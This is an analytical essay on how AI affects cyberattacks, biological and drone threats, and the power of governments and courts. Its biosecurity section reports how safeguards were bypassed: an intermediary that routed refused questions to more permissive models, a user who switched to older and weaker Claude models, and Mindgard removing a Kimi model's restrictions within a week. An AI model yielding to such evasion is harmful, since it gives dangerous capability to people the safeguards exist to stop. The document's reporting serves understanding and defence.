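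Google's counts stop before October. In November Reuters asked 16 technology, insurance and security firms what they had seen since. Most reported that attacks in October were 30 to 100 per cent above the previous year or other months of 2026, according to LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026). Wiz received three times as many requests for investigations. The Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year.

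Other firms saw less change. Rapid7 recorded 41 per cent more attacks but no increase in critical incidents. Sophos and Huntress had about as many cases as a year earlier, though Sophos billed 23 per cent more hours. Part of the rise in requests may come from victims who asked several firms for help because the first could not take their case. Some attackers were short of staff too. When an American company agreed to pay a ransom, the hackers replied that they were too busy and would deal with it later.

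Hackers also stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. Lambert notes that such companies have a long history of thefts, so they are a poor guide to whether AI has made society as a whole less safe.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

A few weeks before Black October, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the fears about Mythos Preview had been wrong. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and that little had changed even though anyone had been able to download it for more than a month. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, there would have been more attacks, but the result would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He added that people who feared open-weight models had in effect made a prediction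 that events could prove false.

Readers objected, and after the October disclosures he reconsidered. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his argument "but I'm nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for the expensive and difficult change facing the software industry. He also gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe. Some critics had told him that nobody prominent had forecast a true disaster. He cited the April quotations in reply and said that what the public and the US government had heard mattered as much as the exact words. He still expects people to muddle through, and thinks open models help keep attack and defence in balance.

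The evidence that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview is mixed. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's test of exploits against part of Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But GLM-5.3 completed few of Irregular's simulated attacks and failed to adapt the PHP exploit. If it is weaker than Mythos Preview at the work real attacks require, we can infer less from a quiet September about what Mythos Preview would have done.

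The timing also matters, because defenders had been searching for flaws with Mythos Preview for more than four months when GLM-5.3 appeared in August. If Mythos had been released openly in April, attackers would have had the same tool on the same day as defenders. It is hard to say how much this head start achieved. If Garrity's count of fixes is roughly right, it achieved very little, and Lambert's comparison is fair. If browser makers, Microsoft and cloud companies quietly fixed thousands of flaws, restricting the model may have prevented some of the trouble that Lambert thinks was unlikely.

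The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, is more pessimistic about the events of October than Lambert is. It reports fears of a "hackpocalypse" in which AI-assisted hackers take down large parts of the internet, and quotes Masatoshi Kumagai, the head of a Japanese internet company, as saying that "the internet itself is now starting to break down". The events of October fit the prediction that repair work would overwhelm security teams much better than they fit the prediction of a hackpocalypse. Most of the websites that went offline did so because their owners switched them off until they had installed the fix.

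### A rush of repairs or lasting disorder?

Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote on 22 October that things would get much worse before they got better, and that defenders had to "hold on for ~18 months". His forecast assumes that most of the trouble comes from old flaws, which defenders will eventually finish fixing. Sundararajan warns that AI companies profit from such advice, because they can sell protection against a danger their own products increase.

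Whether Clinton is right depends largely on how many flaws new code contains. Suppose a program has 1,000 old flaws, and its developers find and fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month while adding *a* new ones. The number of flaws *S* stops changing when

0.1 × *S* = *a*.

If the developers add 5 flaws a month, about 190 remain after 18 months and the number eventually settles at 50. If they add 50 a month, 575 remain after 18 months and the number never falls below 500. They fix 100 flaws in the first month either way, so we can't tell from a rush of repairs which is happening. Better evidence would be whether repeated searches of unchanged code turn up fewer serious flaws each time, and whether flaws in recent code become rarer.

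An increase in duplicates would be an early sign that undiscovered flaws are running out, because searchers would be finding the same ones repeatedly. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may only reflect when it recorded them.

AI could also keep new flaws out of software. In October Anthropic announced that it had checked more than 100 software libraries using formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. The method found errors that years of ordinary testing had missed. Sundararajan points out that somebody must still check that the specification matches what people wanted, and that a proof holds only if its assumptions are true.

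Even if developers win this race, old machines may stay vulnerable for years. Most of the exposed PHP servers Censys identified run version 7.4, which received its last official update four years ago. Their owners would have to upgrade, which can break the website, or find somebody like Surý who still repairs the old version. For now, many of these servers are protected because the exploit is hard to adapt. But open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months, so an open model that can adapt it may arrive long before the last of these servers is gone.

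## Do the lessons of the internet hold for biological weapons and drones?

The internet has survived partly because owners can repair most of the damage, most attackers want money, and a few companies can protect millions of people at once. None of these factors would help much against a deliberately spread disease, and only some of them help against an armed drone. But an attacker using either weapon needs things that can't be downloaded, and usually runs a greater risk of capture than a hacker.

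| | Software attack | Biological attack | Drone attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can victims undo the damage? | Often, if they have backups | No, and it may keep spreading | No, but it stays near the target |
| How quickly can defences change? | Hours to weeks | Months for a new vaccine | Weeks to months, one site at a time |
| Does the attacker need a profit? | Usually | No | Gangs do, militias and terrorists do not |
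| What does it take? | A computer and a good enough model | Biological material, a laboratory and practised hands | An aircraft, explosives and some practice |
| How great is the risk of capture? | Low, especially from abroad | Higher, mostly during preparation | Higher near home, low across a front line |

A shop can restore its website from a backup after a cyberattack, but deaths from a biological or drone attack are permanent. A disease also keeps spreading after the attacker has finished. The WannaCry computer worm did too, but it had a kill switch, and epidemics have no equivalent.

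Medicine also has a patch gap, a delay between designing a fix and getting it to people. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested Covid vaccine that December, and most of the world waited longer.

Online thieves give up on attacks that cost more than they earn, but that limit doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill strangers. However, a disease is a poor way to make money, so the many thieves who attack websites have little reason to use one.

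Someone planning a physical attack has to buy and store materials or equipment and find somewhere to work, which gives suppliers, neighbours and informers a chance to notice. The police can also usually make an arrest where the attacker works. A hacker is not harmed by a failed login, but a failed bomb or a laboratory accident can kill the attacker.

### Separating ability from motive

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the people who could start an epidemic have rarely wanted to. Such a person probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, discipline and a lot to lose. A "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI could give the loner the expert's ability by guiding him through the work over weeks or months and correcting his mistakes,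 as a support technician helps someone fix a computer.

In the earlier example, with one willing person in a million, the expected number of attackers reached 100 once a hundred million people had the means. Suppose that today only 100,000 people have the necessary training, and that one in ten million such people would use it to kill. The expected number today is then 0.01. Of the 10,000-fold rise, a factor of 1,000 comes from the larger number of capable people and a factor of ten from losing the restraint that goes with training. If experts were as willing to kill as anyone else, the expected number would still rise 1,000-fold.

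Some experts have killed people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Amodei counts him, Theodore Kaczynski and the Aum Shinrikyo cult as exceptions, and notes that none of them used a contagious agent.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that violent people may not want to use a disease even if they can. It might infect them, they could not easily aim it at chosen victims, and it does not suit fantasies of armed combat. The work would also take months, and many of them lack the patience. He considers this weak protection, because motives can change and organised terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, are willing to prepare for a long time. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widely available, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over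 several years.

The point about patience deserves more weight than Amodei gives it, at least for now. A chatbot can explain the next step, but it cannot make an unstable person return to a laboratory bench every day for three months. The objection would be weaker if machines did the laboratory work. Amodei also has a commercial interest. He favours laws against this kind of misuse, and Anthropic already pays for filters that block dangerous biology answers, at close to 5 per cent of running costs for some models. A law requiring such filters would cost Anthropic less than competitors that don't have them.

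### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones?

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, ask whether the greater biological danger comes from many people with few resources or from a few powerful actors. They model an attack as a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for weak actors to near certainty for strong ones. The actors' power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones.

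If *N* equally capable actors all try, and each passes every one of *n* independent steps with probability *p*, the expected number of successes is

*N* × *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

The table applies this to two invented groups: a million amateurs who each have a 10 per cent chance of success at every step, and a hundred well-equipped programmes that each have a 90 per cent chance.

| Number of steps | Successes by amateurs | Successes by programmes |
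|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 73 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 |

The large number of amateurs matters a lot when an attack requires a short chain of steps, but almost not at all when the chain is long. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same conclusion with its more realistic curves. If an attack happened, the culprit would probably be a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023) describes the paper as arguing that amateurs and graduate students, as a class, pose most of the danger, but in the model this is true only for short chains.

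AI could help amateurs by removing steps or by making each step easier. If it raised their chance of success at each of the ten steps from 10 to 40 per cent, they would achieve about 105 successes, three times as many as the programmes would. But if it made nine steps easy and left one, perhaps practical laboratory work, almost impossible, little would change.

The model covers ability but omits most of what determines whether anyone tries. A government with a strong weapons programme would have to fear retaliation and the infection of its own people, and few of a million amateurs would make an attempt. Who is likely to be behind an attack therefore depends on motives as well as on the length of the chain.

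### Can AI make a beginner good at laboratory work?

The best evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the companies' filters for dangerous biology questions turned off. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions.

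Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. Sixty-nine per cent of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller stages, the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

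So few people finished that the main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit from AI. The researchers had expected 19 per cent of the internet group to finish. They calculate that, at the actual rate, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. After the trial, they therefore combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

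Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI group's opinion of AI fell over the weeks. The models explained procedures well but often got genetic sequences and materials wrong, and beginners have trouble noticing such errors.

AI helps novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems of this kind. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants said that the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

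A small benefit at each step can compound. If AI made the hypothetical amateurs 1.4 times as likely to pass each of the ten steps, their expected successes would rise 29-fold, but only to 0.003. If the improvement per step were at the top of Hong and colleagues' range, they could expect between one and two successes, still far fewer than the programmes. The trial's tasks were not the steps of an attack, so this calculation shows only how quickly the danger could grow.

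The trial also left out important parts of a real project. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a criminal would have to find, and participants did not have to connect the separate tasks. More importantly, the trial used AI models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

### What have developers found since?

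Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out helping novices. It did so in May, with Claude Opus 4. By January 2026, Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a non-biology science or engineering degree through the whole process. He wrote that AI might already have doubled or tripled the chance of success in several relevant areas by mid-2025. Hong and colleagues' results are compatible with a doubling on a typical task, but a tripling is just outside their range.

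Experts may gain more than beginners. In a test Anthropic reported in 2026, doctoral-level biologists wrote plans for hypothetical catastrophic attacks. They scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully workable. The two trials with novices also suggest that plans are easier to improve than bench work.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that an AI agent using specialised biological software might be able to do things that neither could do alone. Testing the two separately would miss this.

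In September 2026, Anthropic published its first detailed cases of possible biological misuse in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that all five biological cases involved working scientists, and that the company could not say they intended harm. Anthropic also found about 35 research efforts of possible concern in one 30-day period, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

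One user asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help scientists develop vaccines. But Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the application described the researchers as civilians when the project was linked to a military institute. Claude's filter blocked the request. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary that hid its location and passed refused questions to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned with new identities.

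In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages about bird flu with Claude over several weeks. The filters blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's strongest models, but not its older, weaker ones. The safeguards on those older models were meant mainly to stop novices from recreating known weapons, according to Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research*.

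These cases fit Sandberg and Nelson's powerful actors better than they fit Amodei's loner. However, the company chose them as its most notable cases, so they cannot show which group is larger. Beginners may also use open-weight models, where no developer can monitor them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard removed the restrictions from one of Moonshot AI's Kimi models in a week. The model then produced what looked like instructions for several kinds of weapon, though nobody has shown that a beginner could carry them out.

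### How many people attempt mass harm?

Biological attacks have been rare. A 2022 analysis of the Global Terrorism Database, led by the physician Derrick Tin, counted 33 between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths and 806 injuries. Most of the injuries came from one attack. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how, in 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon contaminated salad bars in ten restaurants with salmonella to keep people from voting in a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

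Scientists have seen little misuse of life science research. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) reports on discussions in Switzerland with people from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one participant had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and most rated the risk as very low compared with other crimes and terrorism. They pointed out that the tools had existed for years, yet the anthrax letters were the only large case.

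Past attacks may be a poor guide if some people have been waiting for a more powerful weapon. The blogger jefftk argues in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that a person who wanted humanity to die out would see no point in a smaller attack, which would cause suffering without achieving the goal. Such people would not appear in any count of past attacks. Their number is unknown, though surely very small.

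Airline pilots provide another rough measure, since any of them could kill a planeload of people. Investigators blamed pilots for deliberately crashing airliners in Morocco in 1994, Namibia in 2013 and France in 2015, and suspect the same of several other crashes. If the world averaged 200,000 airline pilots over three decades, three to six such crashes would mean one a year for every one to two million pilots. At that rate, ten million people able to start an epidemic would make five to ten attempts a year.

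That figure is probably too high for an epidemic, because crashing a plane takes minutes and the pilots seem mostly to have wanted to die themselves. But airlines screen their pilots and seldom leave them alone, which should make the rate lower than in the general population. The crashes show that some people with training and a good career still commit mass killings.

### Defences against disease

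AI cannot supply biological material, so controls on suppliers will still matter even if knowledge becomes widely available. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many do so, but American federal law did not require it when Amodei wrote in January 2026. He cites a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. A criminal needs just one supplier that skips these checks, so they protect people only if almost every supplier makes them.

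Once a disease is spreading, early detection limits the damage only if someone acts on it. Health agencies can, for example, look for traces of a new germ in sewage before doctors notice unusual illnesses. If infections double every three days, detecting the outbreak two weeks earlier means catching it when about 25 times fewer people are infected. That could allow officials to trace contacts individually instead of closing a city.

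Cleaning indoor air does not require anyone to identify the germ first. Let *R* be the number of people each patient infects, *c* the share of infections that happen in protected rooms, and *e* the share of those infections that clean air prevents. Each patient then infects

*R* × (1 − *ce*)

others. An epidemic shrinks when this number is below one. If *R* is 2.5 and both *c* and *e* are 80 per cent, it falls to 0.9. If protected rooms account for only 40 per cent of infections, it stays at 1.7, so the epidemic slows but does not stop. Clean air would also do nothing against a germ that spreads by food or touch.

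Buildings can have better ventilation, filters or far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that inactivates germs and appears much safer for people than ordinary germicidal lamps. Researchers are still studying its long-term effects. Unlike vaccines or software patches, these measures don't need an update for each new threat. They would also reduce colds and influenza, so offices and schools have some reason to pay for them before any attack. In a policy framework published in June 2026, Anthropic calls for investment across governments and industries to make biological attacks harder.

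Amodei expects less from defence in biology than in computing, because a germ spreads by itself while people must organise testing, vaccination and treatment for millions. He thinks defenders have some hope of keeping up with AI-driven hacking if they invest enough, and that hacking is much less likely than a biological attack to kill people. Until defences against disease improve, biosecurity has to rely mainly on preventing attacks, whereas internet security can rely far more on repairing the damage afterwards.

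### What cheap drones have changed

Armed groups have used cheap drones for about a decade, so there is more evidence about them than about biological weapons. During the battle for Mosul, Iraq, in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped small munitions from drones of the kind sold to hobbyists. The American general Raymond Thomas described a day when about 70 of the group's drones were in the air and nearly halted the Iraqi advance. Jamming helped the Iraqi army recover, and the army went on to take the city.

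Mexican drug gangs followed, and the Mexican army recorded five attacks with bomb-dropping drones in 2020 and about 260 in the first eight months of 2023. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iraqi militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, attacked more than 100 merchant ships with drones and missiles from November 2023. Many shipping companies avoided the Red Sea for months as a result.

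Cheap drones let small groups attack from the air without airfields or trained pilots, but they have not made those groups equal to states. A gang with shop-bought drones can terrorise a village but cannot close a shipping route. The Houthis, who did the most damage, govern territory and receive weapons and training from Iran.

AI removes some of the remaining limits on small attack drones. A person usually steers the drone by radio, and a jammer can cut the link. Onboard software can then keep the drone on a target the operator has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At $500 a drone, a rise from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the cost of a hit from about $3,300 to $670. More autonomy would also let one operator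 send out many drones.

These figures come from an army at war, and there is little public evidence that non-state groups use AI guidance on a large scale. Some are showing interest in using AI to develop weapons. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic found six attempts to use Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, a category that included armed drones. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, where the context suggests the Houthis were responsible. Explosives are harder to spread than guidance software, which can be copied like any other file.

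Defending against drones can cost far more than attacking with them. American warships in the Red Sea fired missiles costing about $2 million each at drones that probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. A single shot can still make sense, because a $2 million missile is worth firing to protect a $100 million ship from a drone that has more than a 2 per cent chance of sinking it. But if 50 drones cost $20,000 each, the attacker spends $1 million and the defender spends $100 million to fire one missile at each, which no navy can keep up for long.

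Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are much cheaper. Ukraine now uses interceptors that cost a few thousand dollars each. AI guidance makes jamming less useful, so if it spreads, defenders would rely more on physically destroying drones. Over a city, that is dangerous because of falling wreckage and stray bullets.

An attacker's risk of being caught varies. In 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Tennessee and accused him of planning to attack an electricity substation with an explosive drone. He had discussed the plan with undercover agents. But when reports of drones closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day in December 2018, the police could not establish how many drones there had been and never charged anyone.

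Defenders also cannot pool their resources against drones as they do online. Cloudflare can use the same spare capacity to protect a shop in Lima today and a newspaper in Oslo tomorrow. An interceptor has to be within reach of the drone, so an airport's defences do not protect a school on the other side of town. Armies, airports and power stations can pay for their own protection, but most schools and markets will depend on the police finding the attacker before the launch.

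## Would governments and large companies lose power or gain it?

A government can lose power without anyone attacking it. AI makes it easier for people to flood its offices with claims, hide what they are doing and buy better services elsewhere. If they do, the government may keep its army and its laws but control less and less. But AI also makes it cheaper to watch people and enforce rules, which helps whoever owns the most computers.

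### Hammond's argument

The economist Samuel Hammond argues that AI will weaken governments in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He imagines glasses that let anyone see through walls and clothes. Society could get used to nakedness, line its walls and underwear with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everybody's glasses. It could not rely on people agreeing not to wear the glasses, because each person gains by wearing them whatever the others do. Hammond thinks AI will have a similar effect because it extracts information that used to be hidden. For example, software can already work out people's poses in a room from how their bodies disturb a wifi signal.

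Hammond draws on the economist Ronald Coase to explain why large organisations exist. Coase argued that finding a partner, agreeing on terms and checking the work all take time and money. When these transaction costs are high, a company can hire people and give them orders more cheaply than it can make a new contract for every task. Hammond applies this argument to government. Thousands of neighbours could in principle negotiate with a factory over its smoke, but a government can tax the smoke much more easily. If AI agents could negotiate for everybody in seconds, people would need the government less.

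He also expects AI to spread faster outside government than inside it. He attributes slow reform in the United States partly to procurement rules, lawsuits and public-sector unions. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives the example of a tax department whose software correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department still acted late and inconsistently.

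Constitutional rights widen the gap between what the American government and private organisations can do, because the government cannot force suspects to incriminate themselves. The law also stops most employers from using lie detectors, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it if a hidden camera and a good AI model could detect lies. He therefore expects private organisations to do the most intrusive monitoring.

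In the third essay, private services gradually replace public ones. Airports already scan faces and search bags, and people accept this because they want to fly. Hammond expects schools, housing developments and whole cities to offer similar bargains, in which people give up some freedom for safety. His main example is the taxi trade. He says that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90 per cent to about 10 per cent in the five years after Uber and Lyft arrived, and that private ratings replaced a public commission's rules.

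The commission still licenses drivers, however, including Uber's. In 2018 the city limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. The companies took over the daily work of matching passengers with drivers, but the government kept the power to set the rules.

Hammond also describes what might happen if the American government hardly adapts. In the early 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts and tax revenue falls. Later in the decade, neighbourhoods buy their own drones and face-recognition systems. By the 2040s, much of the country is a patchwork of private cities, and few people leave them except to travel between safe zones. He offers this as informed speculation, and one of its assumptions already looks doubtful. He expected the gap between open and closed models to widen by about 2030, but so far it has stayed at a few months. If that continues,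 more people would have access to strong models sooner than he imagined.

### Is the printing press a good comparison?

Hammond assumes that AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which he links to the English Civil War of the 1640s. In his account, cheap printing helped religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church while Parliament was challenging the king.

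There is some evidence that printing caused upheaval. The economist Jared Rubin found in 2014 that towns in the Holy Roman Empire with a press by 1500 were more likely to become Protestant. In England, though, the political crisis came before the surge in pamphlets. Charles I had already run short of money and lost a war against his Scottish subjects when, in 1641, Parliament abolished the court that policed printers. Printers published fewer than a thousand titles in 1640 and about four thousand in 1642. (Hammond dates the collapse of controls to 1643, but Parliament brought licensing back that year.) The government's weakness allowed printing to grow, and printing then probably made the conflict worse.

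Governments also fell in the 1640s in places where the printing press is unlikely to have been the cause. The Ming dynasty collapsed in 1644, centuries after printing became common in China. Rebels in Istanbul deposed the Ottoman sultan in 1648, before anyone there printed books in Turkish. England had printing presses for more than 160 years before its civil war, so the comparison with printing is a poor guide to how quickly AI would affect governments.

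It does not clearly predict weaker governments either. Hammond himself says that the turmoil ended in stronger, more centralised states. He also cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who compared parts of the United States that got railways and telegraphs at different times between 1817 and 1905. They found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became better able to monitor distant officials. Easier access to information can therefore strengthen a state as well as weaken it.

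### What happens when claims cost nothing to make?

Many institutions rely on effort to keep out frivolous claims. Writing a lawsuit or a report used to take hours, so few people did it without a reason. AI removes that effort for the sender, but somebody still has to read the result. In February 2023 the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of stories and temporarily stopped accepting them, which a court usually cannot do with lawsuits.

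A small increase can be enough to cause serious delays. Suppose an office can handle 100 claims a week and claims arrive at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to decision is

1 / (100 − *λ*) weeks,

where *λ* is the average number of claims arriving each week. With 90 claims a week, the average is a tenth of a week. With 99, only 10 per cent more, it is a whole week, and with 101 the backlog grows without limit.

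The best measurements of such a flood come from American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied over 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People representing themselves accounted for about 11 per cent of cases for about two decades, then 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. The rise was concentrated in cases where the main task is to tell a clear story, such as civil rights complaints, and was almost absent from patent and securities cases. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found nearly the same increase, from 11.3 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 16.9 per cent after it.

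Cohen-Sasson found that the total number of cases rose by only 2.9 per cent, to about 37,800 a quarter, partly because lawyers filed slightly fewer. But each self-represented case now seems to create more work. Shah and Levy counted the entries that such cases add to a court's records in their first 180 days. By mid-2025 the total per court was 158 per cent above its average before AI, which reflects both more cases and more activity in each.

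TechSpot describes one of these litigants, a Minnesota man named Donald Sauve, whose handwritten lawsuit failed within a month. He returned and, with help from ChatGPT and Claude, submitted 50 more filings, which court staff had to read and record. The judge dismissed the case again and ordered staff to shred anything further he sent.

How much of the rise AI caused is unclear, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that it caused any. They ran 1,600 complaints through a program that detects AI-written text, which flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. If self-representation had stayed at 11 per cent, about a third of today's self-represented cases would not exist. So even if AI wrote 18 per cent of these complaints, and nobody would have filed them without it, AI-written complaints would explain only about half of the increase. AI's effect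 could be larger, because a detector can miss text that people have rewritten, and someone may decide to sue after talking to a chatbot but write the complaint alone.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes for the rise in people suing without a lawyer, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Household debt has grown since then, and in 2025 the federal government cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves. The article adds that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite for the detector did not include legal documents. These are good reasons to treat AI as one cause among several.

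Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61 per cent of complaints that showed signs of AI drafting, compared with 54 per cent of similar complaints that did not. Many of the complaints with these signs still survived. Some of those plaintiffs probably had good claims that they could not have brought before, and the courts have become more useful to them.

Invented legal citations waste the time of judges and opponents, who look for cases that do not exist. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) counts over 1,000 filings that contain them, some by lawyers. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* counts more than 220 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026. Few people are penalised. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 self-represented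 people have had to pay penalties over their use of AI since mid-2023. The largest penalty, over $66,000 in legal fees, was imposed on a man who said he was training five others to sue with AI. Software can easily check whether a cited case exists, so courts should be able to stop this abuse, but it is harder to check whether a real case supports the argument.

### Public comments and bug reports

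In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7 to 5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning service. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reports that a proposal normally attracts at most a handful of comments. The regulator contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and three of the five who replied said they knew nothing about the emails.

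CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them, and AI's role is unclear. The regulator later judged the emails suspect based on their language and metadata, according to Planning Magazine. Twenty-two state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate in March 2026, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the fees. The emails may not have decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court.

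People faked public opinion before they had chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on internet rules sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 were fake. One 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million of them. Officials can count identical messages as one, but AI can word every message differently.

The programmers who maintain curl, by contrast, received many false, AI-written security reports in 2025. By July, only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. The false reports became so numerous that the programmers stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Daniel Stenberg wrote that false reports were no longer a problem. About 15 or 16 per cent of reports now described real vulnerabilities, as in 2024, but twice as many reports were arriving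 as in 2025, when the number had already more than doubled.

At the same success rate as before, four times as many reports contain four times as many real flaws. Ending the rewards gave people less reason to send junk, but the models had also improved, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. Better AI therefore may not relieve an institution that receives too many claims, because it can replace false claims that staff may ignore with true ones they have to deal with.

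### Forged identities and cheap evasion

Courts, banks and employers also rely on documents, voices and faces that used to be hard to fake. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to thieves after a video call with faked versions of the finance chief and other colleagues. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed a housing lawsuit after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a faked video as witness testimony. Known cases don't show how common forgery is, because the best forgeries go unnoticed. Forgery also lets guilty people claim that genuine recordings are fake.

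Tax rules become weaker when more people can afford to avoid them. Suppose the owner of the candle shop could save $3,000 a year in tax by splitting her business into several partnerships. A lawyer would charge $10,000 a year to manage them, so she pays the tax. If an AI agent manages the partnerships for $100, she and millions of others can do what only rich people did before, and the tax office has to examine every arrangement.

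Bullock and colleagues call this contest a "legibility arms race". The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" to mean a state's ability to see what people own and do, through records such as birth registers and financial reports. AI can help officials make sense of these records, but it can also help people create false identities and complicated finances. Even honest activity may become too much for officials to follow if everybody has several AI agents doing business for them. A tax office could use AI to untangle complicated partnerships if it adopted the software in time and had the staff to act on the results.

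### The narrow corridor

Bullock and colleagues take the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that a free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and a public organised enough to restrain it. A state too weak to keep order is an "absent Leviathan", which leaves people to protect themselves or submit to whoever is strongest locally, while one that the public is too weak to restrain is a "despotic Leviathan". Hammond contrasts Switzerland, whose 26 cantons have considerable independence within one legal order, with Afghanistan, where a weak state gave the Taliban the chance to impose their own order.

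The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does a wide range of mental work at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. If private groups get AGI before officials do, a group with thousands of AI agents might organise people and provide services better than the government. People would then have less reason to pay taxes or obey officials, and the country would move towards an absent Leviathan.

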